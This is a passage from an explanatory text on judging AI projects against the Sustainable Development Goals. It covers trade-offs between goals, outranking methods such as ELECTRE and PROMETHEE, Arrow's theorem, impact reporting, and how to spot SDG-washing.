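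| Environment | 50% | Climate 25%; natural resources 17.5%; pollution 5%; biodiversity 2.5% |
| Social | 20% | Employees' health and well-being, education, and security: 6.7% each |
| Governance | 15% | 15% |
| Global sustainability | 15% | 15% |

They say the weights show relative importance, but acknowledge that people may find them arbitrary and that studies are needed to justify them. The weights also determine how much a gain in one score offsets a loss in another, with some odd results. A rise of 50 points for governance makes up for a fall of 30 points for climate. The governance indicators include ethics guidelines and a committee in charge of AI, so a company could offset a worse climate score by setting up committees. A fall from 100 to 0 on biodiversity would lower its overall score by only 2.5 points.

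Thelisson and colleagues suggest that the index could lead to simple ratings like Nutri-Score, the letter grade on food packaging in several European countries. A single grade would be easy to read, but buyers would not see which harms a company had offset with which benefits.

Using a weighted arithmetic mean also conflicts with the purpose of the index. Thelisson and colleagues want the index to follow "strong sustainability", which requires economic activity to stay within ecological limits. They contrast this with the weaker version they find in the goals, which allows economic gains to replace natural resources. The mean allows the same replacement, because a company can exceed any ecological limit and recover the lost points elsewhere.

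## Deciding when goals conflict

If an assessment combines its scores in a weighted mean, a company can set up an ethics committee to make up for the points it loses for pollution. Most people would reject that trade-off, but few would reject every trade-off between goals, because almost any useful project does some harm. An assessor has to decide which losses on one goal can be offset by gains on another.

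### The case for a single measure

Anyone who chooses between two mixed options accepts some losses for some gains. If the health service chooses A (the large cloud model) over B (the small model on clinic devices), it gets 300 more early diagnoses a year and 10 more points for work, but loses 35 points for equality. By choosing A, its managers treat the gains as worth at least as much as the loss, even if they never discuss it. Supporters of a single measure, usually money, conclude that decision-makers should state the exchange rates they use between goals so that others can challenge them.

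Unstated exchange rates can also lead to plainly bad decisions. Suppose the water utility has a manager in each of two districts. One restricts supply to 50 poor households to save 10 million litres a year. The other could save 40 million litres by restricting 20 households, but refuses. No single rate could have led to both decisions. If both managers had decided the opposite way, the utility would have saved 30 million more litres and restricted 30 fewer households.

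The economist Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that nobody can plan an economy rationally without prices. In *Weak comparability of values as a foundation for ecological economics*, Martinez-Alier, Munda and O'Neill (1998) retell the dispute that followed and side with his opponents. Mises accepted that prices leave things out. The accounts of a hydroelectric scheme would include the beauty of a waterfall it spoiled only through losses that people can value in money, such as fewer tourists. Economists have since found ways to price more of these effects, for example by studying what visitors spend to reach a place.

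### Values without a common unit

Otto Neurath, a philosopher on the other side of that dispute, compared two factories with the same output. One needs 200 workers and 100 tonnes of coal, the other 300 workers and 40 tonnes. To weigh coal against labour, a planner has to judge how much coal later generations will need, which depends on whether solar or water power can replace it. Neurath thought no unit could settle this. Setting a price on carbon dioxide raises the same difficulty today, because it requires a forecast about technology and a judgement about how much future people count.

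Philosophers call things incommensurable if those things have no common measure of value, but disagree about what follows. In *Introduction*, which opens a 1997 collection on the subject, Ruth Chang distinguishes "incommensurable" from "incomparable". People may still be able to say which of two incommensurable things is better, even though they cannot put them on one precise scale, whereas they cannot compare incomparable things at all.

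Joseph Raz made the stronger claim that one option can be neither better than another, nor worse, nor equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains this with his example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but that does not seem right, so Raz concluded that the careers are not equally good either.

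The same can happen with A and B. Suppose a panel thinks that neither is better, and engineers then improve A so that it finds one more patient a year. The panel would probably still not call A better, so it had not judged the two exactly equal in the first place.

Raz's argument has drawn several replies. One is that the panel may not know enough about A and B. John Broome argues that "better" is vague, as "bald" is, so there are borderline cases. Chang proposes a fourth relation, "on a par", for things that are comparable although neither is better and they are not equal. She asks readers to compare the creativity of Mozart with that of a very bad painter, which is easy, and then to imagine a series of slightly better painters ending with Michelangelo. No single small improvement seems enough to make comparison impossible, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too.

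Other philosophers dispute Chang's argument, but extreme cases make it hard to claim that health and equality are never comparable. If B found only five patients a year, nearly everyone would prefer A. For an assessor, the replies differ mainly in whether more research would help. More research would help if the panel lacked information, but not if the options were on a par or "better" were vague.

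Martinez-Alier and colleagues defend weak comparability, the view that people can choose rationally between options without putting every value on one scale. They draw on the philosopher Peter Geach's point that the meaning of "good" depends on the noun that follows it, so a good economist is not necessarily a good person, although all economists are people. Likewise, one AI system may be a better diagnostic tool than another without being a better public service.

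Different groups may also use different standards. According to EnvJustice's glossary entry *Value incommensurability* (2012), this is especially true of subordinate groups. For example, Martinez-Alier and colleagues describe how the Uwa people of Colombia declared their land sacred to keep out foreign oil companies. An offer of money would not address that objection. Martinez-Alier and colleagues do not oppose pricing nature, only deciding by price alone.

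These arguments weaken the case for a single measure but do not defeat it. Choosing A over B shows only that the managers value the gains at least as much as the loss, which puts a limit on the rate at which they would trade one for the other but does not give the exact rate. The two district managers may also have had good reasons to differ if the second group of households would have had no water at all. But where the effects are alike, inconsistent rates harm people needlessly. It seems reasonable to use common rates for losses that money can replace, such as higher electricity bills, and to treat other losses separately.

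### Weak and strong sustainability

Economists disagree in a similar way about nature. Weak sustainability allows a society to replace natural resources with other wealth, such as machines and buildings. Strong sustainability rules this out for critical resources, which human-made goods can't readily replace. Under strong sustainability, a society must maintain each critical resource separately and measure it in physical units.

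Suppose a data centre pumps more groundwater than rain replaces. Under weak sustainability, its owner could make up for this by paying for something of equal value. Under strong sustainability, if the aquifer is critical, the owner has to pump less.

Martinez-Alier and colleagues point out that replacing a weighted sum with separate indicators would not remove the need for judgement. As incomes rise, for instance, sulphur dioxide emissions may fall while carbon dioxide emissions increase, and someone still has to decide whether the environment is better off. Strong sustainability therefore also needs a lower limit for each critical resource.

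Strong sustainability is most convincing where damage is irreversible and the lost resource has no substitute. If it covered every resource, nobody could mine metal for a computer chip, so somebody has to decide which resources are critical. *The Problem of Sustainable AI*, a critique of the idea that AI can be sustainable, reports a broader rule from the ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe: no AI development should lead to economic, social or environmental unsustainability. Under this rule, a social benefit could not excuse serious environmental damage, or vice versa. But the rule needs a threshold for "unsustainable", because almost no system would pass if any harm counted.

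### Putting the biosphere first

The "wedding cake" model, which Johan Rockström and Pavan Sukhdev presented in 2016, arranges the goals in layers:

| Layer | Goals |
|---|---|
| Top | 17 (partnerships) |
| Economy | 8 (work and growth), 9 (industry and innovation), 10 (inequality), 12 (consumption and production) |
| Society | 1 (poverty), 2 (hunger), 3 (health), 4 (education), 5 (gender equality), 7 (energy), 11 (cities), 16 (peace and justice) |
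| Biosphere (base) | 6 (water), 13 (climate), 14 (oceans), 15 (life on land) |

Züger and colleagues use this model in their audits of AI projects. They give priority to the environment, then society, then the economy, because people and economies depend on a liveable planet. This is true of the planet as a whole, but it does not mean that every small environmental harm outweighs any social benefit.

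If an assessor compares the health service's options strictly one layer at a time, A and B tie at 50 on climate, and C (more staff, no AI) is eliminated with 40. A then wins on health, in the next layer, by 90 to 60. The assessor never considers equality, which is in the later economic layer. If B emitted one tonne less than A, B would win however many more patients A found. The model therefore supports environmental limits better than it supports a strict order of comparison.

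A strict order could also be unfair to poor countries. A government whose clinics lack electricity might reasonably accept more emissions in return for many more early diagnoses, especially if rich countries emit far more per person. Defenders of the model can answer that environmental damage often hurts poor people first. This is a good answer for local damage, such as a dry aquifer, which may harm the project's own patients, but a weaker one for 30 tonnes of carbon dioxide, whose effects spread across the world. It would be fairer to keep a global limit on emissions and give poor countries more room within it.

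Martinez-Alier and colleagues note that refusing to trade one value for another does not require ranking one above the other. An assessor can limit how far gains on one goal offset losses on another without putting climate, health and equality in a fixed order of priority.

### Dominance and floors

The simplest method is to look for dominance. One option dominates another if it scores at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. This method needs no weights, and it was enough to rule out the chatbot that would have replaced most of the reception staff. But it cannot decide between A, B and C, since each is better than the others on at least one criterion.

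A floor rules out any option that falls below a minimum score. With a floor of 30 on every criterion, A fails because it scores 20 for equality. B's lowest score is 50 and C's is 40, so both pass. The service could then choose between them by another method, such as the equally weighted arithmetic mean, which is higher for B (53.75) than for C (51.25).

The result depends on the floor. A would pass if the floor were 20 or lower. C would fail too if the floor were 45, because it scores 40 for both health and climate. The assessor should therefore set the floors before seeing the scores, and base them on something outside the comparison, such as a legal limit or the minimum a patient needs.

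Floors also mean that a one-point difference can decide whether a system passes. If the supplier raised A's equality score from 20 to 30, A would pass and, with equal weights, come first with a mean of 57.5. The supplier would then have no reason to raise the score further. A score of 29 would fail even if measurement error could account for the missing point, so results close to the floor should be checked again.

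Sometimes every option fails, including doing nothing. If poor households already get less water than the minimum, rejecting the forecasting system will not bring them up to it. The utility then needs a new option, and should at least avoid making those households worse off in the meantime.

### Outranking

Outranking methods compare options in pairs. In 1965, engineers at the French consultancy SEMA found serious drawbacks in a weighted sum they were using to choose new business activities. They consulted Bernard Roy, who devised ELECTRE, the oldest outranking method. Figueira, Mousseau and Roy (2005), in *Electre Methods*, recommend ELECTRE methods for problems with at least three criteria, particularly if some scores are ordinal, the criteria are very different in kind, or a loss on one criterion should not be offset by a gain on another.

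An option outranks another if there are good enough grounds to call it "at least as good". It has to pass two tests. The criteria in favour must have enough weight between them, and the option must not be much worse on any of the others. Dias and Clímaco (2002), in *Exploring the consequences of imprecise information in choice problems using ELECTRE*, give the simplest version, ELECTRE I, in which x outranks y if:

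- c(x, y) ≥ s, where c(x, y) is the total weight of the criteria on which x scores at least as well as y, and s is a threshold; and
- on every criterion, y's score minus x's score is no more than v, the veto threshold.

Figueira and colleagues compare the weights in this method to voting power. A criterion with a weight of 0.25 has a quarter of the votes whether it favours an option by 1 point or by 50, so the weights are not exchange rates, as they are in a weighted sum. A large gap matters only if it triggers the veto.

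Suppose the health service gives the four criteria equal weights, counts a tie in favour of both options, and sets s at 0.7 and v at 30:

| Claim | Criteria in favour | Weight in favour | Largest gap against | Does it outrank? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is at least as good as B | Health, work, climate (tie) | 0.75 | 35 (equality) | No, because of the veto |
| B is at least as good as A | Equality, climate (tie) | 0.50 | 30 (health) | No |
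| A is at least as good as C | Health, climate | 0.50 | 40 (equality) | No |
| C is at least as good as A | Equality, work | 0.50 | 50 (health) | No |
| B is at least as good as C | Health, climate | 0.50 | 15 (work) | No |
| C is at least as good as B | Equality, work | 0.50 | 20 (health) | No |

A has enough weight in its favour to outrank B, but the veto blocks this because A scores 20 for equality and B scores 55. No other claim reaches the threshold, so no option outranks another.

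The first test needs only the order of the scores, so an assessor could use it with the Danish pluses and minuses. The veto is harder to apply because subtracting one ordinal score from another is meaningless, but the assessor could list the pairs of scores that trigger it, such as −−− against +.

PROMETHEE, which Jean-Pierre Brans introduced in 1982, is another outranking method. In its simplest form, the assessor adds up the weight of the criteria on which each option beats each of the others, averages the results, and subtracts the average weight on which the others beat it:

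| Option | Beats the others on | The others beat it on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.375 | +0.125 |
| B | 0.375 | 0.500 | −0.125 |
| C | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |

A ranks first because this method has no veto. A's equality score could fall to 0 without changing the table. Other forms of PROMETHEE consider the size of the gaps between scores, but even then a good score on one criterion can make up for a bad score on another. An assessor who wants to rule out very unequal access should therefore set a minimum equality score before ranking the options.

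### When no option outranks another

Under ELECTRE, neither of the health service's options outranks the other, which means that they differ too much for the agreed rules to settle the choice. This is different from a tie, in which each option would outrank the other and the managers could toss a coin. If the managers go back to a weighted mean, they should say so, because the mean allows the compensation that they chose the veto to prevent.

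The assessor can first check how firm the result is. No option outranks another even if equality has a weight of 0.4 and the other three criteria have 0.2 each, or if the service uses the earlier swing weights. But C leads B on equality by only 5 points, and later versions of ELECTRE let the assessor ignore differences too small to matter. If gaps of up to 5 points do not count, B is at least as good as C on three of the four criteria and outranks it. The assessor can investigate whether the 5-point gap is real, for example by checking the survey behind the equality scores.

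If people cannot agree on exact weights, Dias and Clímaco recommend accepting a range and looking for conclusions that hold across all of it. If few conclusions hold, they would ask the decision-makers for more information. They also warn against relying on the shortlist that ELECTRE produces, which leaves out any option outranked by something on the list. In one of their examples, the second option outranks the fourth under all five sets of weights they try, yet the fourth is always on the shortlist and the second never is. This happens because an option on the shortlist outranks the second but not the fourth. Readers can spot this if the assessor publishes the comparison between each pair of options.

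A new option may be better than any of the original ones. The health service could use the cloud model in clinics with good internet connections and the small model elsewhere. Suppose this option, E, scores 85 for health, 55 for equality, 60 for work and 50 for climate. E dominates B. It also outranks A, because it scores at least as well on goals that carry 0.75 of the weight and trails by no more than 5 points on any goal. Only C would remain as an alternative. Running two systems may cost more, so the service would also need to check its budget.

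Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can justify a choice when no option is better than the others. Chang argues that justifying a choice requires some comparison between the options, so practical reasoning could not settle a choice between truly incomparable ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Amartya Sen the view that people need only avoid an option that is worse than another. This view is more useful to a health service, which has to make a decision. It would allow the managers to choose A, B or C, or only B or C if they had set a floor that A fails.

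But Chang also shows how a series of such choices can go wrong. Suppose the service replaces A with B, then replaces B with a slightly worse version of A. The service may be able to justify each replacement, because neither is clearly worse than the system before it, but it ends up with a worse system than it started with. To prevent this, the managers can record why they chose each system and compare any replacement with all the earlier ones.

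People who cannot decide using their original criteria often switch to another. In Chang's example, a piano judge who cannot compare two players' talent picks the one whose uncle pays for the event. Health managers might similarly choose the supplier with the most polished demonstration. Price or reliability could be a good reason to prefer one system, but the managers should say they have added it as a criterion.

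### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

Comparing options in pairs can also lead in a circle. Suppose three criteria rank options X, Y and Z like this:

| Place | Health | Equality | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | X | Y | Z |
| Second | Y | Z | X |
| Third | Z | X | Y |

X beats Y on health and climate, Y beats Z on health and equality, and Z beats X on equality and climate. Each option loses to another on two of the three criteria, so whoever sets the order of comparison can decide the result. If the assessor compares X with Y first and then compares the winner with Z, Z wins. Starting with Y and Z makes X the winner, and starting with Z and X makes Y the winner.

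The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings can avoid every problem of this kind. His theorem is about voters, but it also applies if criteria take their place. With at least three options, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

| Condition | Meaning | A method that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A full ranking every time | Whatever the criteria's rankings, the rule puts all the options in a consistent order | ELECTRE, which can leave options incomparable |
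| Unanimity | If X beats Y on every criterion, X ranks above Y | None of the methods above |
| Independence | The order of X and Y depends only on how each criterion ranks those two | The simplest form of PROMETHEE |
| No dictator | No single criterion always overrules all the others | A strict "climate first" order |

The health service's PROMETHEE results show how a method can break the independence condition. C ranks above B when A is in the comparison, but B and C tie when A is removed, even though their scores haven't changed.

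Combining rankings can still be useful despite Arrow's theorem, because many sets of rankings can be combined without trouble and an assessor can choose which condition to give up. Leaving some options unranked seems better than letting one ranking always decide the result unnoticed, because people can see the gap and discuss it.

The theorem covers only methods that use the order of the options, not the distances between their scores. A weighted mean uses the distances, so it breaks the independence condition as stated, because the order of X and Y can change when a gap between their scores grows, even if every criterion still ranks them the same way. But on fixed scales it meets the other three conditions, and adding or removing a third option cannot reverse X and Y. This is an advantage of stating exchange rates, although the quality of the ranking still depends on the quality of the rates.

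### Who gains and who loses

A benefit on a single goal can also hide a conflict, if some people gain and others lose. Suppose the health service would close its visiting clinics to pay for A. The early diagnoses each year might be:

| | Towns | Remote districts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the project | 250 | 100 | 350 |
| With A | 880 | 20 | 900 |
| With B | 420 | 180 | 600 |

A adds 550 early diagnoses overall but takes away 80 from the remote districts. B adds only 250, but both groups gain.

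Economists often treat such losses as a matter of compensation. Munda (2013), in *On the Foundations of Well-Being Economics and Policy*, traces this approach to 1939 work by Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. Under this approach, the cost of a policy is the money that would make its losers as well off as before. In the usual version of the compensation test, a project passes if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if the winners never pay them.

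Munda objects that money cannot make up for some losses, such as the destruction of the Colosseum. Kaldor himself accepted that people could lose something other than money, for example if they had to leave work they enjoyed or felt that a policy interfered with their freedom. Both can happen when an employer introduces AI. A cancer diagnosis that comes too late is an even clearer example of a loss that money cannot make up for. Where money can help, an assessor should count compensation only once the losers have received it.

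The governments that adopted the 2030 Agenda pledged that "no one will be left behind" and said they would try to reach those furthest behind first. On the strictest reading, a project fails if it makes any group worse off. This would rule out A, but also many good reforms, since even closing a harmful system leaves somebody worse off. Giving priority to the people furthest behind is more workable. It favours B, because remote patients start with the worst service and gain 80 diagnoses a year.

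Assessors can apply a floor to each group as well as to the total. To do this, they need separate figures for the groups that might lose, such as poor households, women, disabled people and those in remote areas. A score for Goal 10 is not enough, because equality can improve if a rich group loses while the poorest gain nothing.

### Deliberation by the people affected

When neither evidence nor arithmetic can settle a conflict between goals, the people affected can help decide. Züger and colleagues draw on theories in which the public interest emerges from fair and open negotiation, so nobody can calculate it in advance. Martinez-Alier and colleagues similarly judge a decision partly by how people reached it. They argue that people without specialist training can often learn enough about a method to contribute usefully to the discussion.

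Deliberation can improve the assessment itself. A nurse from a remote clinic might suggest option E, or explain that a connection that looks reliable on a map fails whenever it rains. People can also explain what a score means to them. A tenant may mind going without water for three hours a day less than not knowing which hours. The utility could fix that by publishing a timetable, a solution that people would not have found by weighting the scores.

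The participants may still disagree at the end. If they vote on three options, their votes can form the same cycle as the criteria did, because Arrow's theorem applies to people too. The group should therefore agree beforehand on a way to decide if it cannot reach consensus, as Fourie requires in the 2025 framework for governments.

Deliberation also favors people with spare time, confidence and technical knowledge. A tenant may lose a day's wages to attend a meeting to which a supplier can send a paid expert. Paying people to attend and providing childcare and independent technical advice can reduce this gap, but won't make a tenant as powerful as the utility that controls the water.

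A fair discussion can still produce an unfair result. For example, most of a city's residents might vote to cut off a poor district's water if that kept their own taps running. Basic protections, such as a minimum water supply for every household, should therefore be in place before the discussion starts, and a vote should not be able to remove them.

Some of the people affected by a decision cannot take part in it. Züger and colleagues note that arguments about the public interest tend to concern a particular community at a particular time, while sustainability also concerns people elsewhere and future generations. Assessors can ask residents near a data centre about its noise and water use, but not the people who will live with its emissions in 2100. Someone can represent those future people, but nobody can ask them whether that person does it well. For long-lasting damage, a limit fixed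 in advance protects them better than a representative does.

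## Reporting the result and using it in decisions

When goals conflict, any decision involves some losses, and the people who bear them can challenge the decision only if they know what those losses are. *A Framework for Evaluating and Disclosing the ESG Related Impacts of AI* (Sætra, 2021) includes a table, designed for company reports, that sets benefits and harms side by side for each goal.

### Sætra's table for Goal 8

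Sætra illustrates the table with Goal 8 (decent work and economic growth). Each cell has questions to guide the author, which Sætra drew up from research on AI ethics:

| Part of the table | Benefits | Harms |
|---|---|---|
| Micro level | Does the system help to check that employers respect workers' rights, or help people find decent work? | Does it increase surveillance, or change people's jobs through automation? |
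| Meso level | Does a business, region or sector grow, and do groups such as minorities share in the growth? | Does the growth exclude some groups or widen the gaps between them? |
| Macro level | Does the system contribute to sustainable economic growth? | How much greenhouse gas does it emit? |
| "Ripples to" | Goals that gain from the growth, such as 1 (poverty), 3 (health) and 9 (innovation) | Goals that may suffer, such as 3, 5 (gender equality), 10 (inequality), 13 (climate) and 15 (life on land) |

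The ripples are indirect effects. A separate cell, "ripples from", lists effects that reach Goal 8 through other goals, such as Goals 4 (education) and 9. In the middle, the author briefly summarises the total effect on Goal 8.

The table's main advantage is that gaps are easy to see. If a company fills in every benefit but no harms, half of the table it publishes will be empty. Goal 3 can also appear under both benefits and harms, for example because growth pays for hospitals while constant monitoring makes workers ill.

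But the table doesn't show the size of an effect, its baseline or the strength of the evidence for it. An entry such as "more surveillance" could mean one camera at a warehouse gate or software that records every keystroke. Counting the entries would also count some effects twice. For example, growth that comes from innovation appears in both the Goal 9 table, as a ripple effect on Goal 8, and the Goal 8 table, as a ripple effect from Goal 9.

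The summary in the middle is the riskiest part, because its writer has to weigh surveillance against growth and Sætra gives no method for doing so. Stating the main conflict there would be safer. For the warehouse system, this could be "higher profits for the firm, less control for workers over their pace".

Sætra called the framework a foundation and was still developing the full set of questions. He left companies free to publish the tables in a report, put them online or keep them private. A company that keeps the tables private may still learn from them, but outsiders can't check them.

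### Microsoft's reports for 2018 and 2019

Sætra tried the approach on Microsoft's corporate responsibility reports for 2018 and 2019 and on a separate report about the goals, published in 2020. He chose Microsoft because he knew its reporting, and he looked at similar companies to make sure it was not unusually good or bad.

The 2018 report covered the goals only superficially. The 2019 report did little more, although it put their symbols on its chapter title pages. The separate report covered them in detail, but Microsoft presented it as an account of its contributions, not its overall effect. Most of the evidence was success stories, such as customers in the United Arab Emirates who used Microsoft's cloud service to save energy.

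Sætra objected to what Microsoft had left out of these stories, though he did not think they were false. For instance, Microsoft described using AI to monitor Arctic glaciers without discussing the emissions from AI that help to melt them. It described using AI to detect deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings), but not using AI to make them. It mentioned investing in tools against bias, but did not describe how far this work had got or what it planned to do next. For Goal 8, Sætra would have discussed both the productivity that Microsoft's office software brings and the chance it gives employers to monitor their staff.

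Some of the figures also measured effort rather than results. Microsoft reported donating $1.4 billion worth of software in a year, but that amount doesn't show who used the software or what changed for them.

Sætra's case study is limited because he read documents and measured nothing himself. Microsoft's reports also linked to other reports that he did not analyse, so the company may have disclosed some of the missing harms elsewhere. Even so, anyone who wanted to compare the company's benefits with its harms would have had to gather the information about harms themselves.

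These reports predate the wide use of chatbots. The problem probably persists, since Ketan Joshi's 2026 analysis of weakly supported climate claims included some from Microsoft's and Google's sustainability reports.

### What reporting standards add

Sætra wanted companies to look for effects first and then translate them into an established reporting standard, such as the Global Reporting Initiative's. The Initiative has published a guide linking its standard to all the goals and targets. Starting from a standard's list of figures is quicker, but makes it easy to miss effects that aren't on the list. Sætra gives the example of the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board, which advised that "business ethics issues are not likely to be material" for technology and communications companies. The board did list customer privacy, data security and energy use, but an assessor who collected only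 those figures could overlook a product that manipulates its users.

Sætra (2023), in *The AI ESG protocol*, proposed a flexible tool for disclosing the environmental, social and governance effects of a company's AI capabilities, assets and activities, partly because investors increasingly consider such effects when they value a company or judge its risks. However, harm to other people may not be a risk to the company. For example, the water utility's restrictions on 100 poor households may never affect its profits or credit rating.

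The European Union's sustainability-reporting rules require the largest companies to report both how sustainability issues affect their finances and how the companies affect people and the environment. The rules do not require a separate account for each goal or each AI system. ISO/IEC 42005, the standard on AI impact assessments, is closer to what an assessor of one system needs, but it is only guidance.

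A newer standard, ISO/UNDP 53001, does set requirements for how any organisation manages its contribution to the goals. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and UNDP launched it on 28 September 2026. Under it, an organisation identifies its priorities, sets objectives, builds them into its existing processes and measures its performance over time. ISO and UNDP also intend the standard to work with whatever goals follow the present ones after 2030.

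Meeting the standard is evidence that an organisation has a system for managing its contribution, but the contribution itself may still be small. Organisations may also concentrate on the goals most relevant to their context and stakeholders. A data-centre company could set objectives for education and say little about water or climate, unless the person assessing its system objected. Readers should therefore ask which goals the company left out and why.

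### Relevance to the goals as an entry condition

Assessment against the goals can also determine whether an AI system qualifies for official recognition. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, whose members include governments and international organisations, keeps a registry of open software, data, AI systems and content that anyone may reuse. In November 2026 the alliance had 60 members and had recognised 259 digital public goods. Recognition helps governments find a product and gives them a reason to trust it, but does not oblige anyone to adopt it.

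Applicants must meet the nine requirements in the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Digital Public Goods Standard*. The first is relevance to the goals. Most of the others concern openness, documentation and compliance with the law, and the last requires the product to "do no harm by design".

Relevance to the goals is easy to show. According to the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *1. SDG Relevance*, a good application describes in a few sentences how the product relates to each chosen goal and which targets it helps. It also links to a blog post, news article or similar statement about the product's contribution to society, even if that statement doesn't mention the goals. Applicants should name only the most relevant goals, which discourages long lists, but this part of the application has no place to list goals that the product harms.

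Openness is much harder to show. In a 2025 post, also called *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, Ricardo Mirón Torres, the Alliance's chief technology officer, says developers of an AI system must publish its code, its model and all the data used to train and test it. They must also document its intended uses, performance and known weaknesses, and describe its impact on people and vulnerable groups, how they tested it for bias and security, and what they did about any problems. A fuller risk assessment is optional. The minimum requirements in the post do not mention emissions, although an expert group convened by the Alliance and UNICEF had recommended requiring an estimate of the carbon footprint of training.

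A buyer can therefore learn a lot from recognition about whether a system is open, but much less about its effect on the goals. The Alliance reviews only the design of the core product, not local implementations. This limit is sensible because a registry could hardly inspect every place that uses a product, but it means a city still needs its own assessment.

### The 2026 assessment of AI as a digital public good

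*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, published in June 2026, examines how well the Standard works for AI. The Asian Development Bank commissioned the paper from a team at the United Nations University, who interviewed 20 experts and surveyed 37. They warn that neither openness nor declared alignment with the goals shows whether a system does any good, who benefits or whether anyone is managing its risks. One academic they interviewed said that the public good is the SDGs, not the AI.

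Survey respondents rated how important various attributes are for an AI system that counts as a digital public good. Those who rated public benefit highly also tended to give high ratings to helping achieve the goals. Free access and transparency formed a second cluster. Ratings for being strictly open source were negatively correlated with those for public benefit and helping achieve the goals. The team takes this as a sign that maximum openness can conflict with safe and beneficial results.

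This is weak evidence. With 37 people, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.33 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. The ratings also measure what people consider important, not whether open systems do more or less good. The argument about deployment is stronger, because a licence and a list of goals exist before anyone has used the system and so cannot be evidence of what happened afterwards.

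The team writes in its summary that "very few" AI systems meet the Standard, and Tshilidzi Marwala writes in a foreword that none had yet received formal recognition. The team suspects that the rule on open training data partly explains this, because publishing the data can conflict with privacy, community rights or the law. They suggest allowing controlled access to sensitive data under clear rules.

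In *Navigating Alignment in AI Systems as DPGs*, Gimpel and Mirón Torres (2026) reply on behalf of the Alliance's secretariat that full openness should remain a threshold for listing for now. They accept that some useful systems trained on sensitive data will not meet it. A cancer detector trained on patients' scans might be one, so the lack of a listing is not evidence that a system is harmful or irrelevant to Goal 3.

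Three of the team's ten recommendations would bring the Standard closer to an assessment of effects:

| Recommendation | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Annex on public value and risk | A small set of mandatory indicators covering social and economic value, risks, long-term sustainability and the health of the community that maintains the system |
| Responsibility map | A published list of who answers for data, updates, incidents, complaints and remedies |
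| Funding linked to outcomes | A short report before a public programme adopts a system and further reports during use, covering who it reaches, local fit, costs, harms, maintenance and, where relevant, energy |

Gimpel and Mirón Torres's claim that the Standard's documentation requirements already serve the purpose of the annex is only partly convincing. A developer can document intended uses and known weaknesses before release, but can't yet know which patients a system will help or whom it will leave out. Reports made during use would supply this information. The secretariat regards outcome-linked funding as a matter for development banks, donors and governments. These funders are better placed to ask for the reports because they pay for the deployments.

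The team worries that small groups with few resources could struggle to meet additional reporting requirements, which would favour large developers. A funder could reduce this problem by paying for data collection, or by asking for less reporting from a pilot in one clinic than from a national programme.

### Is "AI for good" a useful category?

Many projects that claim to serve the goals call themselves "AI for good" or "AI for social good". In 2021, Josh Cowls and colleagues argued that the goals are a useful benchmark for such projects. Tsamados, a co-author, explains their reasons in a later policy paper. The goals identify which problems are worth solving, have wide international agreement and come with existing measures of progress. They can also help projects under different goals work together, and help funders see which goals few projects address.

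The researchers did not treat every project with a link to a goal as good. Under their definition, AI for social good has to help with a problem or support a desirable development without introducing new harms or making existing inequalities worse. They surveyed projects between July 2018 and November 2020 and kept those that met five conditions:

- the project addressed at least one goal;
- it used some actual form of AI;
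- people had used it in the field for at least six months;
- somebody had documented a positive impact;
- there was little or no evidence of harmful side effects.

The 108 projects found included at least one for every goal. Goal 3 (health) had the most, while Goals 5 (gender equality), 16 (peace and justice) and 17 (partnerships) each had fewer than five.

The six-month rule makes this survey stricter than the 2020 count of targets, which accepted prototypes. But the last two conditions limit what anyone can learn from it. A project's own website could serve as documentation of its impact, and a project can have no evidence of side effects because nobody looked for any. The survey was meant to collect promising examples, and since the researchers excluded projects with known harms, it cannot show how often AI projects do more harm than good.

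Critics doubt that "AI for good" is a sound starting point. One concern is solutionism, a term popularised by the writer Evgeny Morozov for treating complex social problems as if the right algorithm could solve them. Tsamados shares this concern and warns that some developers test systems in countries with weaker protections for the people involved. He also cites Abeba Birhane and colleagues, who found that influential AI research papers very rarely discuss negative consequences.

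The two sides disagree less than it may seem. Cowls and colleagues use the goals to identify what AI should be used for, and caution that the goals do not define what is bad. The critics argue that choosing a worthy problem doesn't make AI the right response to it. A water shortage is a serious problem under Goal 6, but a city might save more water by repairing pipes than by using AI. The goals are useful for finding neglected problems, but the people running a project still have to show that AI was a good way to tackle them.

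### How to recognise SDG-washing

SDG-washing means claiming to contribute to the goals while leaving out harms or evidence. Sætra accepts that companies could use even a structured framework as window dressing.

Suppose the water utility announces: "Our AI saved 200 million litres last year. It has the potential to save 5 billion litres nationwide and supports Goals 6, 9, 11 and 13." Every part of this could be defensible on its own, yet the announcement shows four common signs of SDG-washing:

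| Sign | In the announcement | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Goals chosen after the fact | The utility planned the project to save water and added Goals 9, 11 and 13 when it wrote the announcement | The original business case or funding application |
| No harms | It omits the 100 households with restricted supply, and the 30 tonnes of carbon dioxide that count against Goal 13 | A list of the goals harmed and the people affected |
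| No baseline | It compares the year with the one before, although new pipes alone would have saved 120 million litres | An estimate of what would have happened without the system |
| Potential reported as impact | The 5 billion litres are the city's 200 million multiplied by 25, as if the whole country had adopted the system | Separate figures for measured and forecast effects |

These errors can compound. The system actually saved 80 million litres, and multiplying that by 25 gives 2 billion. Compared with a simple spreadsheet forecast, AI saved the city only 20 million litres, which makes the national figure 500 million, a tenth of what the utility announced. Even that assumes every other city would do as well as this one.

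None of these signs proves an intention to mislead. A team may discover a benefit it had not planned, and should report it. Readers can check whether it reports unplanned harms as readily. A new system may have only potential benefits to report, which is fine if the team labels them as a forecast and gives a date for checking it. A small organisation may not know how to set a baseline. Even then, readers should give the claim no more credit than its evidence supports.

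The words "can", "could", "enables" and "supports" usually describe what a system might do, while "reduced" and "reached" are claims about what it did. A goal's symbol on a page is not evidence that the system could contribute to that goal or that it has done so.

### Connecting the report to a decision

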